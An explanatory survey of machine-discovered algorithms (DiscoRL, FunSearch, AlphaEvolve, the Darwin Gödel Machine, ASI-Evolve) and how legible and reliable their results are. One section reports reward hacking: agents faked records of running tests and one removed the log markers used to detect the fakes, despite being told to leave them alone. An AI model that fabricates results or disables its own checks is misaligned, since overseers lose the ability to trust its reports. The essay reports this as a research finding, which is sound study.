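DiscoRL is a learning rule for reinforcement learning, in which an agent, such as a program playing a video game, learns from rewards. Human-designed rules usually have the agent predict a specific quantity, such as the total reward it can expect after a move, and use an equation to turn its predictions and rewards into an update. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* had already shown that a search could learn both what to predict and how to use those predictions.

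DiscoRL extends this approach by replacing the equation with a neural network called the meta-network, as Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe in *disco rl*, the web page for their *Nature* article "Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms". The meta-network receives the agent's predictions and rewards and defines the loss, the quantity that the agent's updates are meant to reduce. Some of the predictions have no assigned meaning, so the search can find a use for them.

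The meta-network starts with random weights and is a useless rule at first. Many agents then learn with it, each in its own game, and the search measures how well they do. In simplified form, the inner and outer loops are

θ′ = θ − α∇<sub>θ</sub>*L*<sub>φ</sub>(θ)

φ′ = φ + β∇<sub>φ</sub>*J*(θ′)

where θ stands for the agent's weights, φ for the meta-network's weights, *L*<sub>φ</sub> for the loss that the meta-network defines, and *J* for the agent's performance after its update. The constants α and β set the size of the steps. In the first line, the agent learns using the current rule. In the second, the search improves the rule itself.

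This works because the agent's performance depends on its new weights, which depend on the rule. The search can therefore use calculus to estimate how a small change to any weight in the meta-network would have affected performance. A search that relied on mutation would have to make each change and train agents with it to measure the effect.

Even with guidance, the search took a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows the same procedure, reports that the first version of DiscoRL needed about 600 million steps of play in each Atari game to reach its best rule, or roughly 34.2 billion steps over 57 games.

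This version, Disco57, learned from those 57 games and then outperformed earlier human-designed rules on them. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* article, gives its score as 13.86. This is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, on a scale where 1 is usually human-level play. Disco57 also trained agents successfully in ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games that the search had not used. Those results are better evidence that the rule is generally useful.

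Oh and colleagues then added both collections to the search and produced Disco103, which they tested on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the leading methods across the benchmarks. The rule became stronger as they added more varied games, and it worked for agents much larger than those used in the search.

Oh and colleagues could partly interpret the agents' unlabelled predictions. Some predicted large rewards, and others predicted how varied the agent's choices would be in the near future. These findings help explain the rule, but much less fully than an equation would. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, points out that this analysis covered Disco57, and calls the inner workings of Disco103 an "uninspected black box".

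Disco103 has a memory that carries information from one update to the next, and Luo tested its role by resetting it to zero after every update. In a simple game called Catch, the unmodified rule worked even when the rewards were a thousand times smaller or larger than usual. With the memory reset, the rule still coped with larger rewards but not with smaller ones. The memory apparently helps the rule adjust to the size of the rewards.

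Another of Luo's tests shows how easily an observer can wrongly credit a learned rule for an agent's performance. When the controls in Catch were suddenly reversed, agents using the learned rule Disco103 recovered better than agents using DQN, a well-known human-designed algorithm. However, the DQN agents had a different amount of stored experience to learn from. When Luo made the amounts equal, DQN did slightly better.

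Luo's experiments used small games and were reported in a single-author preprint. They resemble the knock-outs in AutoML-Zero, except that researchers there could also read the line of code they removed. Disco103's weights are public, so anyone can repeat such tests, but the weights can't be read like code.

### Programs, weights and legibility

DiscoRL's search was less blind than Lion's, and its result is harder to interpret. Lion is a few lines of algebra, whereas DiscoRL is a large set of numbers whose roles researchers have to infer from experiments.

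The comparison is somewhat too favorable to Lion, because Chen and colleagues chose it partly for its simplicity and tidied the program before publishing it. But they could tidy it because it was a program, so they could delete a line, rename a variable or replace three operations with an equivalent one. There is no comparable way to tidy a network's weights by hand.

Lion and DiscoRL also do different jobs, and a rule for reinforcement learning may be more complicated than an optimizer. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, 2021) offers a fairer comparison. It describes a search for reinforcement-learning rules that people could interpret. Starting from scratch, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a classic method that corrects earlier predictions using later ones. Starting from DQN, it found two improved versions that resembled recent human-designed fixes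 for DQN's tendency to overestimate rewards. Learned reinforcement-learning rules can therefore be interpretable, although these were tested mainly on simpler problems than DiscoRL's.

The legibility of a discovered algorithm may thus depend as much on the form of the candidates as on how blind the search is. Chen and colleagues chose programs partly because programs are easier to understand, and partly because they expected programs to transfer better to new tasks than learned networks, which had often failed outside the small problems used to train them. DiscoRL's results weaken the argument about transfer. If a network trained on enough different games also works on new ones, a developer who cares only about performance has less reason to require readable code.

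There is also a technical reason why guided search produced illegible results here. Following a gradient requires candidates that can change by tiny amounts, as a network's weights can. A program can't change this way because each instruction is either present or absent. Random mutation has no such requirement, so it can be used on programs. A language model can also edit code directly, using existing knowledge to choose the changes, so a search may be well guided and still produce a program that people can read.

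## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, are evolutionary coding systems. They keep a population of programs, use a language model to mutate them, and select by score. AutoML-Zero evolved programs in much the same way, but without a language model.

Random mutation rarely finds changes that only work together. Suppose an improvement needs one edit that defines a new setting and another that uses it. The first edit alone does nothing and the second alone crashes the program, so selection favours neither. If each edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising by random mutation, both arise together once in a million attempts. A language model can write both at once because it has learned from a lot of human code in which the two go together.

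A language model also needs no list of allowed mutations. Real and colleagues had to choose AutoML-Zero's operations and the ways of altering them, whereas a language model can rewrite any code in an ordinary programming language. However, it is biased towards what people already write. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, note that such a search can recombine and refine patterns from the model's training data, but researchers still debate whether it can find truly new ideas.

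### FunSearch and the cap set problem

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) tested FunSearch on the problem of finding large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, with coordinates that are all 0, 1 or 2, that contains no line. Three different points form a line if their values in every coordinate add up to a multiple of three. In two dimensions, four of the nine points can form a cap set. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions.

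The researchers wrote most of the program, which takes the points in order of priority and adds each one to the set unless it completes a line. FunSearch evolved only the short function that sets the priorities. Each prompt showed the language model two earlier versions, with the better one second, and the heading of a third version for the model to write. In eight dimensions, the best function produced a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

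Only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found the 512-point cap set. At that rate, ten runs would have about a one-in-four chance of finding it. The results took on the order of a million samples from the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model used little context about the problem and served mainly as a source of varied, valid programs with "occasionally interesting ideas". FunSearch was therefore still fairly blind, although it was more reliable on other problems. On the related problem of admissible sets, every run beat the previous best result.

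That problem also shows what people can gain from readable output. If the largest cap set in *n* dimensions has roughly *C*<sup>n</sup> points, admissible sets can be used to prove that *C* is at least a certain size. FunSearch's first program raised this lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that it handled the 12 coordinates in four groups of three. The set it built turned out to stay the same when the three coordinates within any group changed places in rotation. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which made the search space much smaller, and the bound rose to 2.2202. (The best upper bound is 2.756, so *C* remains very uncertain.)

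FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least space. Several evolved rules do this only when the fit is very tight and otherwise choose a roomier bin, which avoids leaving gaps too small for later items. In a test with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than the theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule exceeded that minimum by 0.03%.

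### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve applies the same idea to much larger programs. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a process that starts with a human engineer, who supplies a working program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The starting code can be crude, such as a function that always returns the same number.

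In simplified form, the loop is:

```
repeat until the computing budget runs out:
    parent, inspirations = sample programs from the database
    prompt = instructions + inspirations + parent + their scores
    edit   = language_model(prompt)
    child  = apply edit to parent
    scores = []
    for each test, from easiest to hardest:
        scores += run(test, child)
        if the result is poor, stop testing
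    if child is promising, add child and scores to the database
```

The parent is the program the model will edit, and the inspirations are other programs from the database that may contain useful ideas. The prompt can also include equations, research papers and the output of earlier tests. In a separate process, the model generates instructions for its own prompts, and these instructions also evolve.

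The model usually outputs edits instead of a whole program, each quoting a piece of the existing code and giving its replacement. In an example with an image classifier, the model adds layers and switches the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, with the stated reason that AdamW is generally better. Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones.

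Testing in stages saves computing time because most bad programs fail on small, quick tests. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity.

The database has to keep varied programs as well as high-scoring ones, or every prompt would soon contain near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve combines two methods for this. The first, MAP-Elites, groups programs by features and keeps the best program in each group. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of these features. The second, which FunSearch also used, divides the population into "islands" that evolve separately. Every four hours, FunSearch emptied the worse half of its islands and restarted each with the best program from a surviving island.

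Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a better model | None | Better results |
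| Information in the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, background and feedback |
| Scores | One | One or several |

A search that needs fewer samples can use more computing to test each one. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on one candidate. At that rate, testing 1,000 candidates takes 100,000 hours, while testing a million would take 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years on a single machine.

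FunSearch and AlphaEvolve worked on different tasks, so the drop from millions of proposals to thousands is only a rough measure of how much less blind the proposals became. AlphaEvolve's candidates were also often search programs themselves, so some of the trial and error moved from the language model's proposals into the programs it wrote. On many mathematical problems, each candidate had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far.

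### From 49 multiplications to 48

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the usual method takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks, and again to each multiplication of two blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

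AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers that can include a multiple of the square root of −1) with 48 multiplications instead of 49. The saving grows with the size of the matrices because the method also works on blocks. Matrices of 1,024 × 1,024 need five levels of splitting, so the number of multiplications falls from 49<sup>5</sup> to 48<sup>5</sup>, or by about 10%.

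All methods of this kind have the same form. A method with *R* multiplications computes *R* products,

*M*<sub>r</sub> = (Σ<sub>i</sub> *u*<sub>ri</sub>*a*<sub>i</sub>)(Σ<sub>j</sub> *v*<sub>rj</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub>),

and combines them to get each entry of the answer,

*c*<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>r</sub> *w*<sub>rk</sub>*M*<sub>r</sub>,

where *a* and *b* are the entries of the two matrices. The task is to find values of *u*, *v* and *w* that give the right answer for every pair of matrices. With *R* = 48 and 16 entries per matrix, there are 3 × 16 × 48 = 2,304 values to find.

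AlphaEvolve evolved a program that uses gradients to search for these values, rather than proposing them directly. The original program started from random values, measured how far they were from a correct method, and used Adam to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each new version from several random starts and scored it on the smallest *R* it reached and how often it did so. A program that reaches 49 more reliably than its parent therefore scores better, even if it never reaches 48. The evaluator also rounded the values to whole or half numbers so that any solution would be exact.

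According to Novikov and colleagues, this was the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. The setting is fairly narrow. An earlier system needed only 47 multiplications in arithmetic that uses just 0 and 1, and other methods use fewer than 49 but cannot be applied to blocks. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes. For 3×3 and 5×5 matrices, it only matched the best known result.

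Anyone can check the 48-multiplication method by working through the algebra. But the method is a table of 2,304 values, and a reader can't see from the table why 48 multiplications are enough, though the program that found the values is easier to read.

### Reasons and guesses in the evolved code

Novikov and colleagues published the changes AlphaEvolve made to the matrix program, which took 15 mutations. These were probably a small fraction of the edits the models proposed, if the search used thousands of samples as usual. Many of the changes have comments that state a purpose:

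| Change | Reason in the comments |
|---|---|
| Penalise values that are not whole or half numbers | To push values towards whole or half numbers |
| Penalise large values | Stability |
| Multiply the random starting values by 0.2 | To favour solutions with few multiplications |
| Add noise to the gradients and to the current values | Exploration |
| Add noise to the target | Robustness |
| Randomly replace some values | Exploration |
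| Raise and lower a limit on large values every 2,000 steps | None |
| Replace Adam with AdamW | None |

An engineer could have defended the first penalty in advance. The evaluator rounds every value, and the prompt included a request for nearly whole values, so rewarding them during the search makes sense. The penalty also starts at zero and gradually increases, which lets the program find a rough solution before making it exact. Replacing Adam with AdamW was also a well-informed guess, even without a comment, because AdamW was already a popular successor.

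The random elements look more like trial and error. The program adds noise in three places and overwrites values in a fourth, and the comments contain little justification beyond "exploration" or "robustness". The language model also made each one's strength adjustable down to zero, so later tuning could switch off whatever didn't help. An engineer unsure which of several tricks would work might do the same. In total, the program went from 2 adjustable settings to 13.

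The comments are not always reliable. Next to the line that shrinks the starting values, one comment recommends a smaller scale and the next recommends increasing it slightly. These may be left over from two different mutations. Even when a comment is sensible, researchers would need a test like the deletions in AutoML-Zero to show that the change helped for the stated reason.

### A scheduling rule that engineers could read

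AlphaEvolve's most thoroughly tested result at Google is a few lines of code for assigning jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, so any idle processors it has go to waste. For each new job, Google's scheduler, Borg, lists the machines that could run it and ranks them partly by a score. AlphaEvolve started with the existing scoring rule and evolved a new one.

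Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processing power that the job needs, and *m* the share of its free memory. The evolved rule is

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and the highest score wins. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 GB of memory. One machine has 8 processors and 16 GB free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 5 processors and 80 GB free, so *c* is 0.8, *m* is 0.1 and the score is about −9. The rule prefers the first machine. The second would have been left with one free processor and 72 GB of memory that few jobs could use.

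The formula shows why this happens. The sum *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favours machines whose free resources match the job's needs. The other two terms favour machines with plenty of room. An engineer can work this out in a few minutes, although the code calls *c* and *m* "residuals", which suggests what the job leaves over instead of what it takes.

Google tested the rule in a simulator on records of past workloads, and then on recent workloads that the search had not used. It then introduced the rule in all its data centres and measured an average recovery of 0.7% of its computing resources. This is much stronger evidence than a high score in the simulator, which might not have matched real data centres. The rule could also do little harm, because it only ranked machines that Borg had already approved.

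Google could have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to make the same decisions. Novikov and colleagues write that it chose AlphaEvolve because the evolved code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. These qualities matter in a system that runs all of Google's data centres, where engineers need to find the cause of a fault quickly. Google did not have to choose between readable code and performance, as it would have if the network had performed better.

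### Training kernels and chip circuits

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models that powers it. Chips multiply large matrices in smaller tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and the hardware. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the size, using half of the matrix shapes that Google's developers worked with and keeping the other half for testing. This took days instead of months, and the new rule made the multiplication code, or kernel, 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did. Gemini's total training time fell by 1%, which suggests that the kernel had accounted for about a twentieth of that time.

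In another test, AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had generated for running a transformer. It made one widely used part, FlashAttention, 32% faster. The code was in a format not meant for people to edit, but experts could still check it. Automatic tests compared each new version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

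The result for chip circuits was more modest. AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the design for a TPU to remove unnecessary bits. Other design software would have caught the same inefficiency later. The edit was in Verilog, the language hardware engineers normally use, so they could check it before adding it to an upcoming chip.

Novikov and colleagues describe these gains as moderate and say that each round of feedback, from a discovery to an improved AlphaEvolve, takes months.

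### Which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Novikov and colleagues removed them one at a time, repeating each experiment three times. They did this for matrix multiplication and for the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. (AlphaEvolve had raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.)

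| Version | What changed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | Every prompt contained the original program | Both problems |
| No context | The prompt left out background on the problem | Both problems |
| Small model only | A single small language model wrote all the edits | Matrix multiplication |
| No evolving prompts | The model stopped suggesting its own instructions | Matrix multiplication |
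| One function only | Only the formula for measuring the error could change | Matrix multiplication |

All of these versions did worse than the complete system. The results for context and model size suggest that knowledge made the proposals less blind. If the language model had only supplied random variety, more information or a better model should have made little difference, as seems to have been the case with FunSearch.

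Comparing AlphaEvolve with the version without evolution shows that building on earlier programs is better than repeatedly editing the first one. The comparison leaves open whether AlphaEvolve's elaborate database is better than a simpler way of reusing good programs, but other researchers have since tested this.

Outsiders can't rerun most of this work. Peran and colleagues complain that AlphaEvolve's production results depend on infrastructure that only Google can use. They want researchers to label results from closed systems and report how all runs performed, not only the best. Open alternatives exist for the mathematical problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a free system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. This suggests that the general method works without Google's models, though it isn't evidence about AlphaEvolve's results in Google's data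 centres.

### From research project to product

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a post published on 7 May, a year after the white paper, reports that the system was in regular use for designing Google's chips and had reduced unnecessary writes in the Spanner database by 20%. It also found better rules for managing a cache, which holds recently used data, in two days, when similar work had previously taken months. In science, it helped a neural network find workable solutions to a power-grid problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. These are the developer's own figures, and the post doesn't report how many attempts failed.

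Google opened a private preview of AlphaEvolve to some cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and released the product to all cloud customers on 9 July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects reports from early users. Klarna, a payments company, says it doubled the speed of a training pipeline after testing nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, or about one every five minutes. A language model proposed the changes, but the search still involved a lot of trial and error.

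Customers describe AlphaEvolve's results differently. Klarna's engineers report "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried", while qBraid, a quantum computing company, says it received something its staff could "read, verify, and understand". These descriptions are compatible, since a design can be surprising and still make sense afterwards. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, called one of AlphaEvolve's chip circuits counterintuitive, but engineers still put it into the next generation of TPUs.

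A laboratory at Old Dominion University says that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s formula for death rates in old age "with no prior knowledge of that literature". The researchers may not have put the formula in the prompt, but the language model's training text could easily have included it. The result may therefore partly reflect memorization, unlike AutoML-Zero's rediscovery of backpropagation, which started from basic operations.

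### Tasks that a machine can grade

AlphaEvolve works only when a program can score its candidates. Novikov and colleagues call this the main limitation, because it excludes research that depends on experiments done by hand. FunSearch also needed a score that showed degrees of success. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ruled out searching for mathematical proofs because they saw no way to give useful partial credit to an unfinished proof.

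Even when a score is possible, choosing it can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Coolblue, an online retailer, used AlphaEvolve to improve its sales forecasts, but only people could decide how much worse it was to run out of stock than to order too much. Without an extra penalty for running out, the search could have produced forecasts that scored well but hurt the business. In such cases, automation moves some of the human work from designing the solution to defining success.

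Computer-checked proofs may widen the range of suitable tasks. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes teams of AI agents that improve algorithms for quantum computers. Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) reports that the agents used Gemini 4 and proved their algorithms correct in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Requiring a proof makes it safer to select for speed, because a fast algorithm that gives wrong answers can't pass the check. Many questions in AI research, such as whether a new training method makes a model more honest, have no comparable check.

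## Agents that rewrite their own code and training methods

AlphaEvolve's loop can work on any problem where a program can score the solutions, and improving AI was one of its many uses. Three other systems search specifically for improvements to AI. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, write and run code. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) searches for better network architectures, training data and training algorithms. Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, edits the training code of a small language model.

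| System | What the search changes | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's tools, instructions and working methods | The language model's weights, the benchmark, and the rules for keeping and choosing agents |
| ASI-Evolve | Architecture code, data-cleaning instructions, training algorithms | The tests, the baseline to beat and the first set of research papers |
| Autoresearch | Training code, including the network's design | The data, the score, the time limit and the agent's instructions |

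None of the three retrains the language model that makes its proposals. The Darwin Gödel Machine can give that model better tools. The other two produce better small models but don't use them to run the search.

### From proof to testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber. His Gödel machine, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) dates to 2003, can rewrite any of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would help. It adopts a change if it can prove that

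expected utility after the change > expected utility without it.

Under this rule, it hardly matters how blindly the system searches for changes. A bad change wastes time, but it can't get into the code unless the proof starts from a false assumption.

Zhang and colleagues argue that it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to a realistic AI system's code will improve it. They give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may help or may lead the language model into mistakes, depending on the task and on how the model was trained, and no one can work out which from the code.

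The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests each change on a coding benchmark. A test is much easier to obtain than a proof, but it covers only a sample of tasks and its result is noisy. An agent with an even chance of solving each task will usually score between 37% and 63% on 60 tasks, and still between 43% and 57% on 200. A search that relies on such scores will sometimes keep a useless change and drop a good one.

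### An archive of coding agents

The search began with one simple agent. It had a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files, and the language model behind it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each round then went as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
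3. The parent edits its own code to add the improvement, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and another 140 if it looks like one of the best.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent balances high scores against neglected branches. An agent that solves a share *a* of its tasks and already has *n* working children gets the weight

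*w* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*),

and its chance of selection is proportional to *w*. A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. Weak agents thus keep a small chance of selection, and this paid off. Two of the ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents.

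Most of the improvements would look familiar to a programmer. The agent became able to view selected lines of a file and replace a particular piece of text. It began to reject its answer and try again if it had changed nothing or only the test files. Later versions generated several solutions and had a language model choose among them.

### Scores with and without self-modification

On the main benchmark, SWE-bench, an agent must fix bugs that users reported in Python software. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best open agent designed by people solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same language model. A second benchmark, Polyglot, consists of programming exercises in six languages.

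Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Parent is always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row shows the system without self-modification, where the agents still improve but the agent editing them stays the same. This version achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, so most of the improvement didn't require an agent that had become better at improving agents. The other 11 points are evidence for a self-reinforcing effect. That evidence is somewhat uncertain because a run of the complete system cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 without self-modification. Better agents tended to cost more to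 run, and some of their advantage probably came from making several attempts at each task.

The archive made a larger difference. Without it, one bad edit left every later agent worse off, and the score barely moved.

The final scores are also likely to be a little too high, because the search chose the best agent using the same tasks that produced its score. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. The gain was still substantial on the full benchmark, at 16.5 points compared with 24 on the search tasks.

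Tests with other language models gave mixed results. The best SWE-bench agent worked better with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5% compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent had evolved with o3-mini. With either version of Claude, it beat the starting agent by less than 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements carry over, but the Polyglot changes may mostly have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

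### An agent that removed the evidence

The same system also produced a clear case of reward hacking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a record of running a test instead of running it. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, reports that the agent later read these records and treated them as proof that its code had passed.

Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that did not make up records of tool use. They had the software add markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. A model that made up a record would tend to copy the markers into its own text, so a checking program looked for them there. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real improvements. Another scored 2 after only two modifications because it had removed the markers, so the check could no longer detect the test results it was still inventing.

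The agent had instructions to leave the markers alone, and the checking code was hidden from it. This kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. The researchers caught the cheating because the archive keeps every change, so a person could read the edit and see what it did. Selecting by score alone would have favored the cheating agent over the better one.

### Letting the search procedure change

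Schmidhuber's machine could rewrite all of its code, including the part that looks for improvements, but the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its archive or its rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed to save money. They warn that evolving them too might take exponentially more computing.

Other projects have loosened this restriction. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. This suits a process in which a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent also make the procedure for modifying agents editable. EvoX evolves its search strategy alongside its solutions, according to *EvoDuet* (2026). These systems regain some of the freedom of the original Gödel machine,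 but without its guarantee.

### ASI-Evolve and its two kinds of memory

A coding agent that improves its own code still runs on the same language model. ASI-Evolve tries to improve the methods that produce such models, where one experiment can take tens or hundreds of GPU-hours. Blind search is impractical when each experiment takes that much compute, so Xu and colleagues designed the system to get as much as possible from each one.

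The cycle has four stages: learn, design, experiment and analyse. The system first samples earlier experiments from a database and looks up related entries in its "cognition base", a store of human knowledge that includes design principles and known pitfalls from research papers. A language model then writes a new program and explains the motivation for it. Next, the system runs the experiment and calculates a score. Finally, a language model called the analyser reads the program, the logs and the detailed results, and writes a short report on what seems to have worked or failed. The report goes into the database for later rounds.

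AlphaEvolve also shows its language model earlier programs and their scores. The analyser adds an interpretation, which may help the model avoid repeating a mistake whose cause isn't clear from the score alone. It may also pass on a wrong explanation, because the cycle doesn't require a separate test of each lesson.

#### Architectures

In the first task, ASI-Evolve searched for a more efficient form of attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation in ordinary attention but only doubles it in linear attention, which usually loses some quality. The baseline was the human-designed DeltaNet, and the cognition base started with about 150 entries from 100 papers.

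In 1,773 rounds, the system tested its designs in models with about 20 million parameters and retested the promising ones at 340 million. At that size, 105 designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues trained five of them at 1.3 billion parameters, and the best averaged 52.01% over 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a stronger human design.

Xu and colleagues describe this as nearly three times the gain that Mamba2 made over DeltaNet, which is correct but makes a difference of less than one point sound large. Gated DeltaNet, another human design, scored 6.6 points below DeltaNet on one benchmark, which alone lowered its average by almost half a point. With only one score per design, it is hard to say how much of a 0.97-point lead would remain after retraining. Four of the five evolved designs beat Mamba2, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.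 The search optimised the attention mechanism but not the low-level code that makes it fast, so the designs may run slower than well-tuned human ones.

According to the records, about 52% of all the designs drew on the cognition base, 38% drew on the system's own earlier experiments, and 10% used new ideas. Among the 105 successful designs, 45% drew on earlier experiments and 7% used new ideas. Designs that used new ideas were therefore about a third less likely to succeed than the average design, though this estimate is based on only about seven successes.

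#### Training data

In the second task, the system wrote instructions for cleaning Nemotron-CC, a large collection of web text. During the search, a language model scored each set of instructions by comparing 50 documents before and after cleaning and grading the results from 1 to 10. This takes far less computation than training a model on each version of the data, but it measures only how clean the text looks to a language model.

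Xu and colleagues did run the compute-intensive test at the end, training models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The average score over 18 benchmarks rose from 40.17% with the original text to 44.13% with the cleaned text. DCLM, the best of the other datasets in the comparison, reached 42.42%.

Four multiple-choice benchmarks account for about 3.5 points of the 3.96-point gain. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 46.1%. Guessing would give 25%, so the first model could barely answer such questions, and the cleaned data may partly have taught the second model how to handle the format. On several other benchmarks, including HellaSwag, which tests common sense, the cleaned data gave worse results.

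#### Training algorithms

The third task was to improve on GRPO, an algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model answer the same problem several times, then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. One evolved algorithm compares the answers in pairs instead. Leaving out its other changes, the training signal for answer *i* is

*A*<sub>i</sub> = average over the other answers *j* of tanh(*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>j</sub>),

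where *r* is an answer's reward. The function tanh keeps every comparison between −1 and 1, so a single extreme reward can't dominate. The algorithm also randomly ignores some of the most influential words during an update, to keep the model from relying on particular keywords. Another evolved algorithm sets a budget for how far an update can move the model.

Xu and colleagues report that in 300 rounds, ten algorithms beat GRPO on a model with 4 billion parameters, and three of them still gave statistically significant improvements at 14 billion. The best raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 20.00% to 31.67%, which is three or four more correct answers out of 30. On OlympiadBench, a larger set and so a more reliable measure, the score rose from 45.92% to 50.96%.

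#### What the knowledge store and analyser contributed

Xu and colleagues removed each of the two parts in turn, but only on a geometry puzzle. The puzzle is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each trial takes little computing, so they could run each version three times.

Without the cognition base, the search started slowly and sometimes scored low for a long time, but it eventually found good approaches by trial and error and kept improving. Without the analyser, it started well and then stalled, although some runs still reached the best known score. This suggests that the human knowledge in the cognition base mainly gave the search a better start, while the analyser's written lessons kept it improving.

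That makes sense, but circle packing gives fast and exact feedback, and the analyser is meant to interpret feedback that is slow and confusing. The analyser might matter more in AI research, as Xu and colleagues expect, or its explanations might be less reliable there. The three main tasks had no such comparison, so their results don't show how much either part contributed to the better architectures, data and algorithms.

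### Karpathy's autoresearch

Autoresearch is much simpler and has no archive or analyser. It has three files (techntrek, 2026). The first prepares the data, and the agent may not edit it. The second contains the training code, which the agent can edit, and the third holds a person's written instructions.

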